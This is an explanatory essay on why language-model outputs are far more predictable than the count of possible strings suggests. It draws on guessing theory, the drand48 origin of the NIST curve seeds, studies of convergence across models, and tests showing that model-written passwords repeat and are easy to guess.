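# Why a huge number of possible outputs does not make a language model's output hard to guess

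## What does the number of possible outputs say about how hard one is to guess?

A language model is a program that writes text by choosing one small piece after another from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces, it could write 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of just twenty pieces, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. People who make claims about the security or safety of these models often rely on numbers like that one.

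This counting argument starts from the huge number of possibilities and leads to two conclusions. The first is that nobody will guess the right one by chance, which is why a password written by a model can look strong, and why a secret phrase that unlocks a hidden ability can look safe. The second is that a match cannot be coincidence. On this reasoning, a model that writes out a paragraph of a novel word for word must have memorised the novel.

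Both conclusions follow if every string is equally likely. A language model's outputs are far from equally likely, because training moves probability towards the few continuations that fit and away from the rest. The *nominal space* is the set of all strings that the format allows, whatever their probability. Its size is easy to compute, but you can infer little from it about how hard an output is to guess unless you know how the probability is spread over those strings.

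### How a model draws a string

The pieces, called tokens, are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. *Sampling* means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities.

A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before a token is drawn. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For example, three candidate tokens might have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. In the limit, called *greedy decoding*, the model always takes its most likely next token, so the same prompt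 gives the same answer. The nominal space is as large as ever under greedy decoding, but someone who can run the same model on the same prompt can get the output without guessing.

A string's *generation probability* is the probability that a model produces exactly that string from a given prompt in a single sample. It is the product of the probabilities of the string's tokens, each computed from what came before it. If each of twenty successive tokens has probability 0.9, the string has generation probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, even though the format allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings. At 0.5 per token, the figure is about one in a million, which is still 94 orders of magnitude higher than if all the strings were equally likely. Real models fall at different points on this scale depending on the prompt, and researchers often describe the spread by a branching factor, the effective number of plausible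 next tokens.

### What the difficulty depends on

How hard a target is to guess depends on how it was chosen. Christiansen, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Brute force searching, the typical set and Guesswork* that a uniform choice gives the most work to an attacker who knows the list of candidates and can try them one by one. Any other way of choosing makes the target easier to guess, but you can't tell how much easier from the length of the list.

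How hard a string is to guess also depends on what the guesser knows. Security analysts usually assume the worst case, in which the guesser knows the process that produced the target but not the outcome. That guesser's best strategy is to try the possible values in order of decreasing probability. *Guessing and Entropy* (Massey, 1994), a paper that much later work builds on, starts from this strategy. A string's position in that order is its *guess rank*. A guesser who knows less tries strings in a worse order, so the same string can have a low rank for someone who knows the process and an extremely high one for everyone else.

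How hard an output is to guess also depends on the number of guesses allowed. The best possible chance of success in k guesses is the sum of the k largest probabilities, however many other outputs are possible. An online login that locks after ten failures and a stolen file that an attacker can test offline a trillion times therefore need very different secrets.

Sometimes nobody works through a list and the model does the drawing, as when a developer asks whether a model will ever emit one particular string. If that string has generation probability p, the chance of at least one hit in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a thousand, a single sample will almost certainly miss. A thousand samples hit with probability 63%, and three thousand with probability 95%. For a truly random 128-bit string, p is 2⁻¹²⁸, and even a billion samples leave the chance near 2⁻⁹⁸. So a rare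 output is a safe bet or a near-certainty depending on how many times people run the model. (The formula needs the same p in every sample. Changing the prompt changes p, sometimes drastically.)

Feedback on partial guesses can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. A lock with four ten-digit wheels has 10,000 settings, but if each wheel clicks at the right digit, forty tries are always enough. For a string of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, feedback after each token cuts the worst case from 10¹⁰⁰ tries to two million. *Minimum Guesswork with an Unreliable Oracle* (2018) states that someone who may ask any yes-or-no question about a secret needs, on average, about as many questions as the secret has bits of entropy. If they may only ask whether the secret is one particular value, the number of guesses they need grows at least exponentially with the entropy. For 128 uniformly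 random bits, that is 128 questions compared with about 2¹²⁷ guesses.

### Entropy, and which entropy

An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. *Shannon entropy* is the average surprise of a draw from the distribution, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. *Min-entropy* is −log₂ of the most likely outcome's probability, so with m bits of min-entropy, the best single guess succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If all N outcomes are equally likely, both measures equal log₂ N, and the counting argument gives the right answer. Otherwise the two measures differ, sometimes by a lot.

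Suppose a source returns one fixed string half the time and 128 random bits the other half. Its Shannon entropy is about 65 bits, with 1 bit from which case occurs and ½ × 128 = 64 bits from the random case. Its min-entropy is only 1 bit, because an attacker who knows the fixed string has a one-in-two chance of guessing the output on the first try. A Shannon entropy of 65 bits therefore doesn't mean that an attacker needs about 2⁶⁵ guesses.

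Massey showed that Shannon entropy, H, sets a lower bound on the average number of guesses but no upper bound. If H is at least 2 bits, the average under the best strategy is at least ¼ · 2ᴴ + 1. The proof uses the geometric distribution, whose probabilities shrink by a constant factor at each step. It has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given average number of guesses, so any other distribution with the same entropy needs at least as many guesses on average. Rioul's *Variations on a Theme by Massey* (2021) gives a tighter bound when H exceeds about 2.08 bits, and the improvement approaches a factor of 4/e, or about 1.47, as H grows.

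Entropy gives no useful upper bound on the average number of guesses. Massey built a family of distributions in which the entropy shrinks towards zero while the average number of guesses stays at any chosen value. In one member of the family, a single string comes up 99.9% of the time, and otherwise the output is picked evenly from about two million others. The distribution's entropy is 0.03 bits, but the average number of guesses is about 1,000, because one time in a thousand the guesser has to try an average of about a million strings.

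| Source | Shannon entropy | Min-entropy | Chance that the first guess works | Average number of guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 random bits | 128 bits | 128 bits | 2⁻¹²⁸ | about 2¹²⁷ |
| One fixed string half the time, otherwise 128 random bits | about 65 bits | 1 bit | 50% | about 2¹²⁶ |
| One string 99.9% of the time, otherwise one of two million | 0.03 bits | 0.001 bits | 99.9% | about 1,000 |

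The middle row also shows why the average is a poor measure of security. The average is 2¹²⁶ guesses, yet half of all attacks succeed on the first guess. Pliam (1998), in *The Disparity between Work and Entropy in Cryptology*, described the idea that entropy indicates an attacker's work as a common misconception. Glaser (2025), in *Exploring Marginal Guesswork with the Theorem of Berry-Esséen*, summarizes a sharper result that Pliam published in 2000: Shannon entropy alone gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of guesses an attacker needs for a chosen chance of success below 100%. With the half-fixed source, an attacker needs one guess for a 50% chance of success but about 2¹²² guesses for a 51% chance.

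The Rényi entropy of order ½ does track the average number of guesses. Glaser credits Erdal Arikan with showing in 1996 that it bounds this average for a finite list of candidates. It equals 2 log₂ Σ√pᵢ, and the square roots give unlikely outcomes much more weight than Shannon's formula does. For the half-fixed source it comes to 127 bits, which fits the true average of 2¹²⁶. A defender who worries about the first few guesses should instead use the min-entropy, or the sum of the k largest probabilities if the attacker gets k tries.

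A security claim therefore depends on the *effective entropy* of an output, which is the uncertainty that remains given everything the guesser knows, measured in the way that fits the threat. The same string can have different effective entropies for two people who know different things, and both can be far below the logarithm of the number of possible outputs.

The probability of a coincidence should also be calculated assuming the innocent explanation is true. Suppose two companies' chatbots give an identical twenty-token answer and someone alleges copying. The chance of an accidental match would be one in 10¹⁰⁰ only if an independently built chatbot chose every token uniformly at random. If it would give that answer 12% of the time, the match multiplies the odds of copying by at most about eight. And if the accuser compared a thousand answers before finding a match, the formula for n samples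 applies, and at least one accidental match was almost certain.

### The seeds of the NIST elliptic curves

A cryptography puzzle that lasted a quarter of a century and ended in October 2026 depended on this difference between a string's length and the process that produced it.

Much of the internet relies on ECDSA, a digital signature method that uses elliptic curves. Arithmetic on the points of such a curve is easy to run forwards and, as far as anybody knows, impractical to reverse. The US standards agency NIST published a set of curves for this purpose in 2000. They have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, calculated modulo a large prime (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). The standard derives b by hashing a 160-bit number, the seed, and prints each seed so that anyone can repeat the calculation. (A hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can steer the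 output.) The seeds came from the National Security Agency, which didn't explain them, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). The agency had put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, and some people suspected that here too it had tried seed after seed until one produced a value of b that gave a curve it could break.

The best clue came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who had supplied the seeds. He recalled hashing a joke, something like "Jerry deserves a raise", probably with a counter attached, but could no longer remember the exact wording. In 2023, after Solinas's death, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered a prize for the missing inputs and suggested that password crackers try English sentences that mentioned Jerry. The podcast Security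 Cryptography Whatever (2023) also looked forward to someone finding an intelligible English string. Valsorda warned that the recollections might be wrong, and the searches failed.

Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's Claude model without mentioning the phrase theory. The model found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds were the output of drand48, an ordinary random number generator from the standard C library, started from the computer's clock, and no phrase was involved.

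Valsorda (2026) describes the recipe in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, and he checked it by writing his own version. The program passed the current time, in whole seconds since 1970, to the generator and then drew bytes from it, with every 20 bytes making a candidate seed. It hashed each candidate and moved on to the next 20 bytes if the result was not a valid curve. The run for P-256, one of the most widely used of the curves, began on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC, and the published seed was the 1,842nd candidate. The run for P-224 began on 3 April 1998, and the published seed was the 7,026th candidate.

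A 160-bit string nominally has 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, but the generator's internal state has only 48 bits. That state determines everything that follows, so the generator can produce at most 2⁴⁸ different seeds. The clock narrows this further, because 1997 and 1998 contain only about 63 million seconds, or 26 bits. The position in the sequence adds at most 13 bits if one checks the first 8,192 candidates of each run. Someone who knows the recipe and the rough date therefore faces about 39 bits of effective entropy, and an ordinary computer can generate 2³⁹ candidates in hours.

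The people who searched for phrases had skill and computing power, and the hash function they used was very fast to try, as Valsorda noted at the time. But they were searching the wrong distribution. The true seeds have no meaningful guess rank in an ordering of jokes about Jerry, so a thousand times more hardware would not have helped. Even the estimate for the counter depended on the assumed process. Valsorda had put a 99% chance on a value below 1,175 for P-256, and the seed turned out to be candidate 1,842.

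The generator's structure left patterns in its output that guided the search, so the solution did not require trying every possibility. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), an account of Anthropic's findings, reports that the model suspected a C-library generator from the 1990s and tested whether chunks of each seed looked like consecutive outputs of one. Some of the seeds for a related family of curves had a zero as the top bit of every 32-bit word. Anthropic put the probability of this occurring by chance at 1 in 5,810, but it is expected from a function in the drand48 family that returns 31 bits at a time. For the main seeds, a standard algebraic technique recovered the generator's internal state. Since the generator runs backwards as easily as forwards, the model could then step back to the clock reading that started it.

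The counting argument works as evidence here. Suppose the P-256 seed had been the hash of a joke. A hash bears no relation to drand48, so the chance of finding it among 2³⁹ clock-started candidates is about 2³⁹ ÷ 2¹⁶⁰, or 2⁻¹²¹. This calculation accounts for every candidate the search could have tried, and it gives the probability of a match if the rival explanation were true. All ten seeds for curves of this type, five from NIST and five from an older standard, came from drand48 started from a clock value.

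The finding does not weaken the curves, because the seeds had been public since 2000 and no signature's security ever depended on keeping them secret. If a private signing key had been made by the same recipe, an attacker could find it by the search just described. The open worry was whether the NSA had tried many seeds to find one that gave a weak curve. A small effective entropy eases that worry because it limits how many curves the NSA could have tried. Most candidates yield no valid curve, so a dishonest designer would have had fewer usable options than the 39 bits that a searcher has to cover. Valsorda counts any second in 1997–98 and any of the first sixteen usable candidates after it, which gives "barely 30 bits of freedom". In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to use 70 bits of freedom in the choice of seed to hit a hypothetical class of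 2⁶¹ weak curves. Valsorda concludes that the NSA could not have done this with barely 30 bits.

For reasons that remain unexplained, the procedure yields about twice as many usable seeds as the standards contain. In the P-256 run, for example, candidate 876 was usable but was skipped. Valsorda suspects a bug or a quirk in how the program validated candidates, though none of the explanations he tried fits well. His figure of sixteen candidates per run easily allows for the skipped ones.

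## How concentrated are the outputs of language models?

Before training, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary roughly the same probability. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, runs the model over a vast amount of text and adjusts it to give a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. The penalty at each position is log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that token. The average penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often each token comes next in similar contexts. In most contexts only a few tokens ever come next, so training moves probability onto them.

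A model at this stage, called a base model, must still allow for many kinds of text. A question on a web page might be followed by an answer or by more questions from the same exam. Developers then tune the model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on example conversations, where a helpful answer nearly always follows a question. In preference tuning, they reward it for answers that get higher ratings from people or from a "reward model" that predicts people's ratings.

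Preference tuning can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in probability. A common version maximises the reward r minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the earlier model. At the optimum, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). If two answers were equally likely before tuning and their rewards differ by 0.5, then with β = 0.1 one becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other. Yet a small difference in reward may be a poor guide to which answer people would rate higher. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests and found that reward model scores matched human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality. Some of that drop is automatic, since correlations shrink when the answers differ less.

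### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the *branching factor* to measure how much choice remains. It is the exponential of the entropy per token, B = exp(H/N), where H is the Shannon entropy of an N-token output in natural-log units. A model that chose evenly among B tokens at every step would have the same entropy, so B is the effective number of plausible next tokens.

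Computing H exactly would mean summing over every possible output, so Yang and colleagues estimate it by sampling. For each prompt, they draw 50 outputs at temperature 1, limiting each step to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. For short outputs, they compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities at every step and average over the steps. This takes too much memory for long outputs, so for those they use the log-likelihood in the form −(1/N) ln p, where p is the probability of generating the output under the same 90% rule. They average the results over the 50 outputs, take the exponential, and average over the prompts.

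The log-likelihood can approximate the entropy because a token's expected surprise, before the model draws it, equals the entropy at that step. The actual surprise may be higher or lower, but the deviations average zero whatever tokens came before, so they tend to cancel. The typical error per token shrinks like 1/√N, where N is the number of tokens. For a small Llama 3 model, it fell to a practical level within about 20 tokens.

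Yang and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on tasks that ranged from exam questions to story writing. Tuning made the branching factor 2 to 5 times smaller overall and up to ten times smaller at the first positions of the output, where it could fall from about 12 to 1.2. Tuning had a larger effect than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

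The table applies these values to an output of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000.

| Choice at each step | Bits per token | Bits in 100 tokens | Equivalent number of equally likely outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any token, with equal probability | 17.0 | about 1,700 | about 10⁵¹¹ |
| Branching factor of 12 | 3.6 | 358 | about 10¹⁰⁸ |
| Branching factor of 1.2 | 0.26 | 26 | about 83 million |

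This is only an illustration, because 12 and 1.2 are values for the start of an output and the factor varies by position. The factor usually falls as the output grows, in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt is a meaningless random string. Yang and colleagues tested whether the model's own text causes the decline by replacing the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random tokens. The factor jumped at that point, then generally fell again as the model continued.

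More ordinary surprises can raise the branching factor too. In one test, the prompt described an agent with a plan and ended with a message from its environment. A message that upset the plan, such as one saying that a cart was blocking a warehouse robot's route, usually led to a higher branching factor than a routine progress report. The rise was smallest in the most heavily tuned models. The branching factor measured on one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the branching factor on another.

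Much of the narrowness seems to exist in the base model already. Yang and colleagues let a large base model write, but had a small tuned model supply a word whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. The small model supplied most of its words early in the output, and the base model's branching factor then fell sharply. Tuning may mostly steer a model onto predictable paths that pre-training created.

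These factors are rough underestimates, because keeping only the top 90% of probability lowers the measured entropy and 50 samples miss some of the rare, more varied outputs. The factor also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparisons between model families are unreliable. The Llama models date from 2023 and 2024, but tuning also lowered the factor in Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025.

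The branching factor is an average, which matters more for guessing. The half-fixed source described earlier would have a branching factor of about 1.6 for 100-token outputs, even though the first guess works half the time. The factor also counts different wordings as different outputs, so it doesn't measure how many distinct ideas a model produces.

### Do different models give the same answers?

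Someone who can't run the model that wrote a password or invented a package name may be able to run another one. How much that helps them guess the output depends on how similar the two models are.

Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, and analysed 25 of the models in detail, using 50 answers from each model to each request. They measured the similarity between pairs of answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, with 1 as the maximum score. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

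Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores need a better baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues describe the unrelated pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical pair scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with at least 61% of pairs in the *Artificial Hivemind* data. Some real convergence remains after this correction, but a score of 0.8 can't establish that two answers express the same idea.

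Counting the ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85% used a river, so the min-entropy of the idea is about 0.23 bits, however much the wording varies. Most of the rarer comparisons appeared only in answers that listed several. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and the study includes no human answers as a baseline.

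*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asks models for single words and counts exact matches, so it uses no embeddings. It put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, generally eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. The most common answer made up at least 80% of the total in 28 of the 96 categories, and 58% in the median category. When models were asked simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity", which gives a min-entropy of 1.1 bits even though any English word was allowed.

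You need to know about the habit to exploit it. The models gave 122 different words in reply to that request, and someone guessing those words in order of their frequency in ordinary text would try 112 others before "serendipity". Even when a model doesn't give its most common answer, its answer is often predictable. When a model asked for a condiment did not answer ketchup, it answered mustard 91% of the time.

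People agree with each other less than this. Parikh used surveys from around 2004 in which American undergraduates listed examples of various categories. Across 20 shared categories, the most popular first answer averaged 36% among the students and 69% among the models. Only 31% of students named oak first. Each student contributed one first answer and each model contributed eight, so Parikh also ran the comparison with a single vote per model. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the most popular answer then averaged 34% among the students and 75% among the models.

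Supervised fine-tuning appears to produce much of the agreement. Parikh tested checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. The base model gave the panel's favourite answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning and changed little in later stages. Part of the increase comes from the model learning to answer questions. When Parikh compared the probabilities of the panel's most popular answers, the base model already ranked the favourite first in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning did not raise that figure. This fits the result that a few words from a tuned model can make a base model's output predictable.

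Models still differ in the words and phrases they use most, which shows in longer texts. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open models, in 15 forms and on 248 subjects. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. But "plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of the poems by Google's Gemma 3 models, depending on the model's size, and in no more than 2% of any other model's. The Ministral 3 models opened 17% of their poems with "in twilight's hush". So if you know only that a Ministral 3 model wrote a poem, you have about a one-in-six chance of guessing its first three words.

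The same poems also contain many rarer choices. Every model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, but the most common 1% of rhyming pairs accounted for 31% to 50% of all uses. In a collection of 1,442 published human poems, the figure was 12%. This comparison is rough because the human collection is much smaller and has a different mix of forms and subjects.

### Are newer models more alike?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They sorted the models into nine groups by release date and measured the average distance between answers from different providers' models within each group. On a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, this distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34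 to just above 0.32. Both trends were downward in all 1,000 resamplings of the models.

The ideas themselves may have converged less than the creativity test suggests. Each model answered each prompt once, and for that test Patel and colleagues embedded the whole list of uses as one text, so a shared format could make the lists look more alike. Parikh ran into this problem in a pilot, where one model looked like the clearest outlier because of its verbosity and formatting. When it had to answer in one word, the same model was in the more conventional half.

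Parikh's exact-match results differ by company. The census scores each model by how surprising its answers are, in bits, given the other models' answers. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen releases became more conventional. Claude models did too, up to Opus 4.5, which had the lowest score in the panel at 1.00 bits. Some later Claude models were less conventional, including Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98 bits. When Parikh compared only models of the same tier (small with small, flagship with flagship), there was no clear trend across the six main providers. Reasoning before the answer may contribute to the convergence. Of 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

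Schaeffer and colleagues also found an average similarity of 0.805 among answers from the same model in their newer set, about what Jiang and colleagues had reported for older models. The prompts differed, so this is only a rough comparison. I would not expect a new release to be harder to guess merely because it is new.

### Raising the temperature and asking for variety

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities of all tokens, including nonsensical ones. Suppose one good answer has probability 0.99, nine other good answers have 0.001 each, and 100,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.001. At a temperature of 1.5, the combined probability of the nine alternatives rises from 0.9% to about 6%, while that of nonsense rises from 0.1% to 30%. At a temperature of 2, the probability of nonsense reaches 89%, and that of the nine alternatives falls back to 2.5%.

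Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that real models give a few tokens most of the probability and spread the rest over a long tail of valid and invalid tokens. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. Software can cut off the tail before it draws a token, but a strict cut-off removes valid tokens and a loose one keeps invalid ones.

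These losses multiply over the length of an output. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which, when tokens are ranked by probability, all the valid ones come first and each token is less likely than the one before it by a constant factor. They measure variety as the effective number of valid outputs divided by the number that exist. If the temperature is low enough to make almost every output valid, each step with more than one valid option cuts the variety roughly in half or more. After ten such steps, at most about a thousandth is left.

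Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the top one. Even so, 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this result is weak evidence about other methods, because the human evaluations of min-p do not show that it increases variety.

Sometimes the temperature setting has no effect. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, which should make answers repeatable, 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards. A claim that depends on a particular temperature therefore needs a check that the service applies it.

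Asking for variety changes the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. Under the strongest ones, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

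A request for something unusual can also have a predictable answer. In an earlier round of the census, Parikh asked 44 models for a fruit and got only four different ones. Asking for an unusual fruit produced twelve, but durian made up 44% of the answers and the top three fruits made up 84%.

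## Are passwords hard to guess when a language model writes them?

Researchers tested the counting argument on human passwords long before language models wrote any. Websites that require a capital letter, a digit and a symbol rely on this argument, because using more kinds of character makes more strings possible. Whether the passwords also become harder to guess depends on how people choose among those strings, which leaked password lists show.

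### What leaked passwords showed

An early NIST guideline for login systems scored each password policy in bits. The first character counted for 4 bits, each of the next seven for 2, and each of the next twelve for 1.5, with a bonus of 6 bits for requiring capitals and non-letters. The guideline then treated a password from a policy that scored H bits as if it were a random H-bit key, so that k guesses would succeed with probability k/2ᴴ.

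Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues tested this in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies* (2010), using passwords from RockYou, a maker of social-network apps that had lost 32 million of them to a hacker. They ranked five million of the passwords by frequency and tried them in that order on another million. Passwords of seven or more characters scored 16 bits, so the guideline allowed an attacker 64 guesses, which should have opened at most 1 account in 1,024. The 64 guesses opened 3.2% of accounts, about 33 times that limit. Passwords of ten or more characters scored 21 bits, so the guideline allowed 2,048 guesses, which opened 7.1%.

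The score was wrong in the other direction too. At 16 bits, 65,536 guesses should open every account, but 50,000 guesses opened only about a quarter of them. No single number of bits can fit both the popular passwords and the rare ones. Banning the 50,000 most common passwords helped a lot, but the allowed guesses still opened nearly nine times as many accounts as the guideline intended. (RockYou had no single policy, so Weir and colleagues imitated one by sorting the passwords by length. People who are forced to use ten characters may choose worse ones than people who volunteer them.)

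Yahoo then let Bonneau count the passwords of 69 million users for *The science of guessing* (2012), the largest collection anyone had studied. A server scrambled each password with a secret key, and the team destroyed the key before the analysis, so Bonneau could see how often each password occurred but not what it was. The most common password belonged to 1.08% of users, which gives a min-entropy of 6.5 bits. Ten guesses per account would open about 1.8% of accounts, as if the passwords were random 9-bit strings. Opening half the accounts would take about as much work as if the passwords were random strings of roughly 20 bits.

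Bonneau rejected Shannon entropy and the average number of guesses as measures of password strength. More than twenty RockYou users appeared to have random 128-bit strings as passwords, and those accounts alone push the average above 2¹⁰⁶ guesses. Yahoo passwords were similarly weak across groups of users. Users who had stored a payment card with Yahoo avoided the very worst passwords more often, but they did no better against a long attack. The worst mismatch Bonneau found was guessing French speakers' passwords from a list of Vietnamese speakers' most common passwords, which cut the success rate only by a factor of 4.8.

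NIST has since dropped the scoring approach. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbid rules about character types and require a check against a list of common, expected or leaked passwords. They also require a limit on failed logins, and at least 15 characters where the password is the only protection. An appendix, *Strength of Passwords*, justifies the ban on character rules by noting that someone who would have picked "password" tends to pick "Password1!" when a site requires a capital, a digit and a symbol. It also says that the entropy of passwords people choose is hard to estimate, and uses length as a simpler guide.

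### Guessers that learn from leaks

A language model trained on a ranked list of leaked passwords can also assign a probability to passwords that are not on the list.

In *PassGPT+*, Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari (2026) further trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 9.5 million RockYou passwords of at most ten characters, then used it to generate 100 million guesses. These matched 22.5% of 2.4 million other RockYou passwords, and 17.7% of a similar number from a leak in 2020. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ strings of ten keyboard characters, so the model made guesses equal to only about two trillionths of that number. The test was harder because it excluded every password that also appeared in the training data, and so most of the popular ones. Anand and colleagues changed the starting point, size and length of training all at once compared with an earlier model, so they can't tell how much the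 knowledge of ordinary English contributed.

Language models guess passwords much better when they have personal information about the user. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (Zou, An and Wang, 2025) presents PassLLM, a system that uses open models trained on leaked passwords. Given personal details about ordinary users, PassLLM found the passwords of 12.5% to 31.6% of them within 100 guesses per user, depending on the dataset. An attacker could make that many guesses on a live login page that doesn't lock quickly.

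Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *When Intelligence Fails*. They gave three small models, none trained on passwords, the profiles of 20,000 invented people and asked for ten guesses at each person's password. None of the models guessed even 1.5% of the passwords. Simple rules that combine names and dates did far better, though the paper gives the success rate of the best-known rule-based method as 21.9% in a table and 33.07% in the text. The invented passwords are a bigger problem than this inconsistency, because any method's success depends on how the passwords were invented. I think the result shows that small general-purpose models put password guesses in a poor order. It doesn't show that a guesser who has learned from real passwords would need many guesses.

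All of these guessers need leaked human passwords to learn from. When a model writes the password, anyone with access to the same model can draw as many samples as they like from the distribution that produced it.

### Fifty passwords from each model

In early 2026, the cybersecurity firm Irregular asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to "generate a password" in 50 fresh conversations. (Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* is undated, but OECD's *AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn* (2026) recorded the finding in a public incident database on 18 February.) A typical password had 16 characters, with capital and lowercase letters, digits and symbols. KeePass, a password manager, rated one of the passwords at around 100 bits, and another strength meter estimated that it would take centuries to crack.

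The 50 conversations produced only 30 different passwords. One came up 18 times, three came up twice, and the other 26 came up once. If the passwords had 100 bits of entropy, even one repeat would be practically impossible.

More than half of the 50 passwords began with a capital G, and six particular characters appeared in all of them. No password used the same character twice, perhaps because a repeat looks less random. A random string of 16 characters, drawn from the 70 that Irregular counts as available, would avoid repeats only about 16% of the time, so 50 in a row without a repeat would be extremely unlikely.

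OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually offered several passwords at once, 135 over 50 runs. Irregular looked at the first one in each response. In its published list, 44 of the 50 begin with a small v, and 20 share their first seven characters. Google's Gemini 3 Flash began 41 of its 50 with the letter K, in one case or the other. (Irregular's text puts this at "almost half", but its list has 20 capitals and 21 small letters.)

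In these two sets, GPT-5.2 repeated one whole password once, and Gemini 3 Flash repeated none. Only Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same password in a third of its output. In 50 samples from either of the other two models, a password with a 10% probability would very likely have appeared at least twice. But one with a 1% probability could easily have gone unnoticed, and it would still be about as common as the most popular password at Yahoo.

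The three lists also have no passwords in common, so a guesser needs to know or guess which model wrote the password. By contrast, people in different countries share many of their worst passwords.

When Irregular asked Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, for a picture of a secure password on a sticky note stuck to a monitor, the note tended to show the example password from a famous web comic about password strength.

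### Does a higher temperature help?

Irregular ran the main test at a temperature of 0.7. The coding agent that wrote the test scripts chose this value, and the researchers noticed only later.

They then tried Claude Opus 4.6 at 1.0, the highest value Anthropic allows, but only ten times. The favourite came up twice. Irregular concludes that the distribution doesn't look significantly different, which is true, but ten samples could hardly have shown a difference. Two out of ten fits a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%. At a temperature of 0, all ten answers were the favourite. (So the setting took effect here, unlike in Parikh's census.)

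Of the ten passwords generated at temperature 1.0, two were the most common password from the first run, and two more matched passwords that had each appeared once in that run. Someone who had saved the 30 passwords from the first run would have guessed four of these ten, even though the temperature had changed.

### How many bits do these passwords have?

Irregular estimates the Shannon entropy of a Claude password at about 27 bits and that of a GPT-5.2 password at about 20 bits, compared with 98 and over 120 bits for random strings of the same lengths. It used a different method for each model.

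For Claude, it computed the entropy of each character position separately and added the results. For example, the first character was G 52% of the time, k 18%, and one of five other letters otherwise, which gives 2.08 bits of entropy, compared with 6.13 for a random character. Repeating the calculation for all 16 positions in the published list does give a total of about 27 bits.

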